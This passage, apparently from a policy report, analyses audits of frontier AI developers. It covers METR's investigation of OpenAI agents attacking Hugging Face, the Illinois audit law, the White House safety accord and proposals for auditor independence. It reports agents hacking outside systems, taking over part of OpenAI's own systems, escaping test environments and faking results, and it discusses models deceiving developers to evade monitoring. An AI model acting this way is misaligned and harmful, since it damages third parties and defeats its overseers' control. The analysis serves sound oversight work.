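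Outsiders can compare two accounts of the same events, which is rare. Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's 37-page report contains no code and less technical detail than Hugging Face's. It also omits the exact instructions OpenAI gave the agents. METR describes those instructions only in general terms, although one of its seven questions was about them.

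### Whether the investigation was independent

Critics praised the investigators' work but objected to the terms. They thought three people were too few and that OpenAI should not have chosen the dates the investigation covered, which left out the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's own systems. Some said that no other industry would call a report independent if the company under investigation could edit it and decide whether to invite the investigators again. They wanted something closer to an air accident inquiry, in which investigators don't need the airline's permission. One critic argued that METR should have withdrawn when it learned that agents had begun coordinating before the period its records covered.

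METR had answered part of this in advance. The report lists what it doesn't cover, so a careful reader won't mistake it for an inquiry into root causes. METR says in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies and that it didn't want to discourage them from inviting outsiders after serious incidents. It admits these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It still stands by its substantive claims and praises OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data on request.

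Auditors seldom admit to this kind of pressure, and METR deserves credit for doing so, but the admission also makes the report harder to use. Accountants would call the pressure a self-interest threat, though here it came from the hope of future access rather than a fee. The findings on numbers and timing are probably reliable, because OpenAI had the same records and could easily dispute a false figure. The report's emphasis is less certain, because a reader can't tell which criticisms METR softened, or whether it would have described OpenAI's cooperation so warmly if it hadn't hoped to return.

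The alternative at the time may have been no outside report, since OpenAI was under no evident obligation to let anyone in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has since asked for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with the ability to run the models involved and analyse training data. With that access, investigators could have run the missing experiment on motive and checked OpenAI's account of training. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

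## Mandatory and promised audits of the largest developers in the United States

No American law yet requires a frontier developer to admit a safety auditor, so OpenAI could have turned METR's investigators away. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and six companies have promised the White House that they will each hire an outside auditor by the end of 2026. Neither the Illinois requirement nor the companies' promise obliges a developer to explain why a model behaved as it did.

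### Who has to be audited in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues write that Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, and that it acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers.

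The audits apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Later training counts towards the total. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it through reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law applies. An insurer or airline that only rents the model has no duties under the Act.

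A fixed threshold may soon become outdated if developers learn to train strong models with less computing power. Brundage and colleagues avoid this by defining frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best.

The Act deals only with catastrophic risks. A risk counts if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do this in one of three ways:

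- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or a crime such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A wrongly flagged storm claim or a hiring tool that favours men would fall far short of this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a much wider range of problems, including ordinary errors that harm users, theft of user data, and addiction to AI.

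### What the auditor checks

From 1 January 2028, each of these developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. The audits start on the same date, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The first auditors may be checking a framework that Illinois has required for only a few weeks, although California already requires one. The Act sets no deadline for completing an audit.

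The developer writes the content of the framework, which must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about such risks, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it uses outsiders to test its models.

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to ask every new model 100 expert questions about biological weapons, and to use extra filters if the model gets more than 20 right. The auditor can check that the test took place, that the score was 14, and that the people who approved the release saw the result. A developer that had set the limit at 60 would comply just as well. The auditor is mostly checking the company against standards it chose, although the law makes those standards binding.

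In the report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act's requirements and explain any material deviation. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to put the framework into practice. The report must list who took part in the audit, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they saw, and the lead auditor signs it. Readers would learn far more about how the auditors worked than they do from New York's hiring audits.

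The Act is less clear about how confident the auditor has to be. It calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't specify reasonable or limited assurance, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work and both report substantial compliance.

### No duty to explain the model

The audit provisions require the auditor to explain only deviations from the Act, such as a skipped test. If a model attacks another company's computers, the developer doesn't have to find out why unless its own framework requires it.

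The rules on incidents don't fill this gap. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, but the report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description. Without physical harm or a catastrophe, an incident qualifies only if a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach might not have qualified, since nobody died or was injured.

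Two other provisions could lead to explanations indirectly. A developer could promise in its framework to investigate the causes of certain failures, and the auditor would then have to check whether it had done so. But the developer could later drop the promise, as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days.

The Act also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those that were reasonable and made in good faith. If a developer announced that its agents had attacked a power company only because a test was badly designed, and that customers had nothing to fear, an auditor could reasonably ask for the evidence. A plausible explanation that turned out to be wrong would probably not break the law, and a developer can also avoid the ban by offering no explanation.

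### Access, independence and publication

The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the Act. The access provision doesn't mention model weights, a model's internal activity or interviews with staff. Because the audit is about compliance, a developer could argue that the auditor doesn't need to look inside the model. That argument would be weaker if the framework itself relied on such evidence. For instance, a developer that cites readings of a model's internal activity to show that it isn't hiding its abilities should expect the auditor to ask for those readings.

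The developer may protect its secrets by making auditors work on its premises and restricting note-taking and copying. This makes a leak less likely but the audit harder to check. Accountants keep working papers so that someone else can follow how they reached their conclusion. An auditor who has to leave the evidence behind may have little to support a finding that the developer disputes.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Illinois General Assembly didn't create a licence for auditors or limit how many years a developer can keep the same one. The text also doesn't expressly stop a firm from helping to write a framework and then auditing it, though professional standards might. The auditor would have to disclose the conflict.

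Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the developer can make the permitted redactions even when officials ask to see the report. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a serious finding might need other legal powers to read the removed text. METR told readers that OpenAI had removed nothing important without a note in the text, but the Illinois law doesn't require auditors to vouch for redactions in this way.

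Only the state attorney general can sue a developer for skipping the audit or breaking its own framework. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a second-level audit costs $1 million or more, so the penalty for skipping a first audit might be no more than the cost of a good one. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. New York's employers had a similar reason to keep bad hiring audits private. A famous AI company would probably worry more about the bad publicity from refusing a legally required audit than about the penalty.

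### Other states and Congress

California and New York have comparable laws on frontier models but don't require audits, according to a client note from the law firm Cooley. Both states require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. Levi and colleagues note that California allows 15 days for a report, while Illinois and New York allow 72 hours. California is still working out how to apply its law. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that the state's choices will affect how the rest of the country and other governments regulate AI.

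Two other California bills concern the auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers, who would have gained some protection from lawsuits once certified. Such protection gives developers a strong reason to take part, but it makes a careless certificate more harmful, because an injured person might find it harder to sue. AB 1405 would make AI auditors enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about them. Enrolment is weaker than a licence that requires an exam or experience, but the public would at least know who the auditors were. Virginia's HB 797, like SB 813, took up the idea of state-approved private verifiers. None of the three bills had made audits of frontier developers compulsory by July 2026, when Illinois became the first state to do so.

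At the federal level, proposals include the FRONTIER Act and a draft from Anthropic, and neither had become law by early December 2026.

If a federal law, regulation or guidance document requires equivalent audits and incident reports, the Illinois Act allows the state to let developers comply with that instead. A developer that opts in and then breaks the federal standard also breaks Illinois law. Illinois could therefore enforce a federal guideline that has no penalties of its own, at least against developers that had chosen to follow it.

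### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work. An independent outside "auditor or evaluator" should also assess them, and a committee of independent directors should receive all their reports and make sure the company fixes the problems.

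The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start". On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It would have been useful to have an auditor who could read those warnings and ask who had dismissed them.

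The September text had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to some with the administration's AI task force, in what *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) calls a "nonbinding accord". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The list does not name the auditors or set a deadline for them to finish.

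The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they might use. This may not be a problem, because financial auditors also start work before a company closes its books. But a company will be tempted to ask its new auditor for help with the standards, and the auditor would then be assessing its own work. Each company will also have its own standards, as with the Illinois frameworks.

| | Illinois law | White House accord |
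|---|---|---|
| Force | Penalties of up to $3 million | Voluntary |
| Auditor needed | From January 2028 | By 31 December 2026 |
| What the auditor assesses | Compliance with the Act and the developer's own framework | Whether the developer's controls work |
| Who may do it | A competent firm with access to experts in frontier model safety | Undefined |
| Meaning of "independent" | No financial interest, and no fee that depends on the result | Undefined |
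| Who must receive the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | A committee of the board |

Desai, whose firm sells this kind of assurance, warns that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different quality. She thinks a good team needs both people who understand how models behave and people who know how to examine a company's controls. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" adds to the uncertainty, because a firm that spent three weeks trying to make a model write malware could count as an evaluator, even though it would have produced evidence for an audit rather than an audit.

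The accord does set a better test than the Illinois law, because it concerns whether the controls stop models from breaking into other systems. That is a fact about the models, and a company can't satisfy an honest auditor on it just by following its own paperwork. To fix a failed control, the company would also need some idea of why it failed. But an auditor without guaranteed access may struggle to determine whether the controls work, and customers may never learn the result.

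The industry may also be allowed to write the missing definitions. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force's chair, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the companies set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety standards. American stockbrokers already have such a body, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Clayton used to chair. Without similar supervision, the six companies would set the tests they have to pass.

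### What each assurance level can say about causes

Neither the Illinois law nor the accord specifies how thorough an audit must be. Brundage and colleagues propose AI Assurance Levels that could fill that gap, because an audit's level shows how much the auditor had to take on trust. They recommend level 1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon.

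The audit levels range from a few weeks or months of mostly external testing to continuous inspection with full access. At the first level, auditors look at one system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. From the second level up, they look at risks across the company. The fourth level, which isn't feasible yet, would let them rule out any significant deception by the company.

An auditor at the first level can still learn something about causes. If the developer's model flags fewer storm claims when the auditor changes the claimants' addresses to a richer neighbourhood, the address affects the result, whatever the company says. But the auditor can't tell whether the model uses the address to estimate flood risk or as a stand-in for the claimant's income, or be sure that customers will get the same model.

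At the fourth level, the auditor could remove that last doubt. With the model's weights, training data and full history, the auditor could also test the developer's explanation against the model's internal activity, although the interpretability tools for this still miss a lot.

The levels measure how well an auditor can guard against a dishonest company, so a higher level does not mean a better explanation of the model's behaviour. An excellent audit at the fourth level might establish with near certainty that the developer had hidden nothing and had no idea why the model flagged the claim.

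The authors include people from METR, Apollo Research, AIUC and UL Solutions, organisations that could be paid for this kind of work and so have some interest in there being more audits.

### Evaluators inside the companies

A yearly audit may come too late for the auditor to find out why a model misbehaved. Suppose a developer changes its training in March, staff notice in April that the model has begun to ignore instructions, and managers decide in May to release it anyway. An auditor who arrives in November will find a polished memo about the release, but the people who objected may have moved to other projects, and the company may have deleted the version of the model that worried them.

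Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside the developers, where they could ask their questions in April. The main argument for this is that only insiders see enough, including models the company never releases, tests it stopped halfway, and disagreements nobody wrote down in a report. Insiders would also know which records to request, whereas METR's team learned only by sampling that its first set of records covered about 30 per cent of the activity.

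Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, and Lilian Edwards, a law professor, have raised objections about capture and redaction. Capture happens when evaluators come to see things as the company does, even without bribery. Evaluators who eat lunch with the engineers every day, admire their work and hope for a job at the company may start to give them the benefit of the doubt. Redaction is a problem even if the evaluators stay independent, because a company that decides what they may publish can leave the public with only the reassuring parts.

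These objections apply most strongly to evaluators who are at a company by invitation. METR admitted that wanting to keep good relations with AI companies had influenced its drafting, even though it had spent only six days at OpenAI's offices, and an evaluator based permanently at a company would have more to lose.

Better terms could help with both problems. Brundage and colleagues propose waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They would let a company correct factual errors in a report but not influence its conclusions. Evaluators could also have the right to send a full report to a regulator, so that the company would control only the public version. The Illinois law doesn't give evaluators this right.

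Embedded evaluators and annual auditors could usefully do different jobs. The evaluators would learn things early, and an auditor who had never worked at the developer would check, among other things, whether the evaluators had become too comfortable there. Similarly, internal auditors at banks check the work of model validators.

### Private auditors or public inspectors

Some critics would prefer government inspectors, because a company can't choose or replace them. Government inspectors can also have access from inside. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants and moves them after some years so that they don't get too close to the operator.

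Brundage and colleagues reply that governments shouldn't have to supply all the necessary expertise, staff and speed. This is a fair point, because a few companies employ so many of the people who understand frontier models. But the shortage in government is partly a matter of money, and Britain's AI Security Institute has shown that a public body can test the strongest models before release.

Public inspectors can also lack independence, because politicians may control their jobs even though developers do not. CAISSI, the US government's testing centre, is an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that has staked its reputation on American leadership in AI may not welcome news that an American model is unsafe. It might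 also be tempted to treat a company it dislikes more harshly.

Brundage and colleagues prefer a compromise in which another body oversees private auditors. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created a body that inspects the firms that audit public companies. A similar non-profit for AI could set standards, subject to government approval, and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This would deal with incompetent or compliant auditors better than the Illinois law does, because at present a developer there could hire almost any firm that could show some expertise, but it wouldn't change who pays the auditors.

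### What developers fear

Cost is probably the weakest objection to audits for the companies that Illinois covers. A $1 million audit would take 0.2 per cent of the revenue of a developer just above the $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. Senior engineers' time and any delay to a release could cost more than the fee. Cost would be a stronger objection for smaller developers if customers came to expect the same audits from them, which is why Desai wants requirements to match the risks.

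The fear of leaks is more serious, because each auditor with access to a model's weights or security plans is another person a thief could bribe or hack. The usual answer is to let only a few members of the audit team see the most sensitive material, at the developer's offices. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having AI systems summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. METR's AI analysts made enough mistakes to show that someone with access to the original material would have to check those summaries.

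Developers also worry that an honest audit report could be used against them. Cooley warns that reports could lead regulators to unresolved risks or gaps between policy and practice, and that the findings could be used as evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to consider which parts of the process legal privilege might protect. Levi and colleagues suggest running a trial audit before the law requires one, so that companies can fix problems early.

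A trial audit could do a lot of good if it led the developer to fix faults. But a company whose lawyers worry mainly about evidence that could be used against it may write less down, and an auditor who asks why a model misbehaved depends on what people wrote at the time. The law could reduce this problem by treating faults more leniently when the developer found, recorded and fixed them. The Illinois Act lets penalties vary with the severity of the violation, but doesn't promise to reduce them for candour.

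The last worry is that the law will settle on standards too soon. If every auditor used the same list of questions about biological weapons, developers could train their models to do well on that list, and the scores would mean less each year. Brundage and colleagues also worry that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and would let auditors choose their own methods and change the scope as problems emerge. Illinois has set hardly any standards, so it has mostly avoided this problem. But its first auditors will have to decide for themselves how much evidence is enough, and developers will be able to choose the auditors who require the least.
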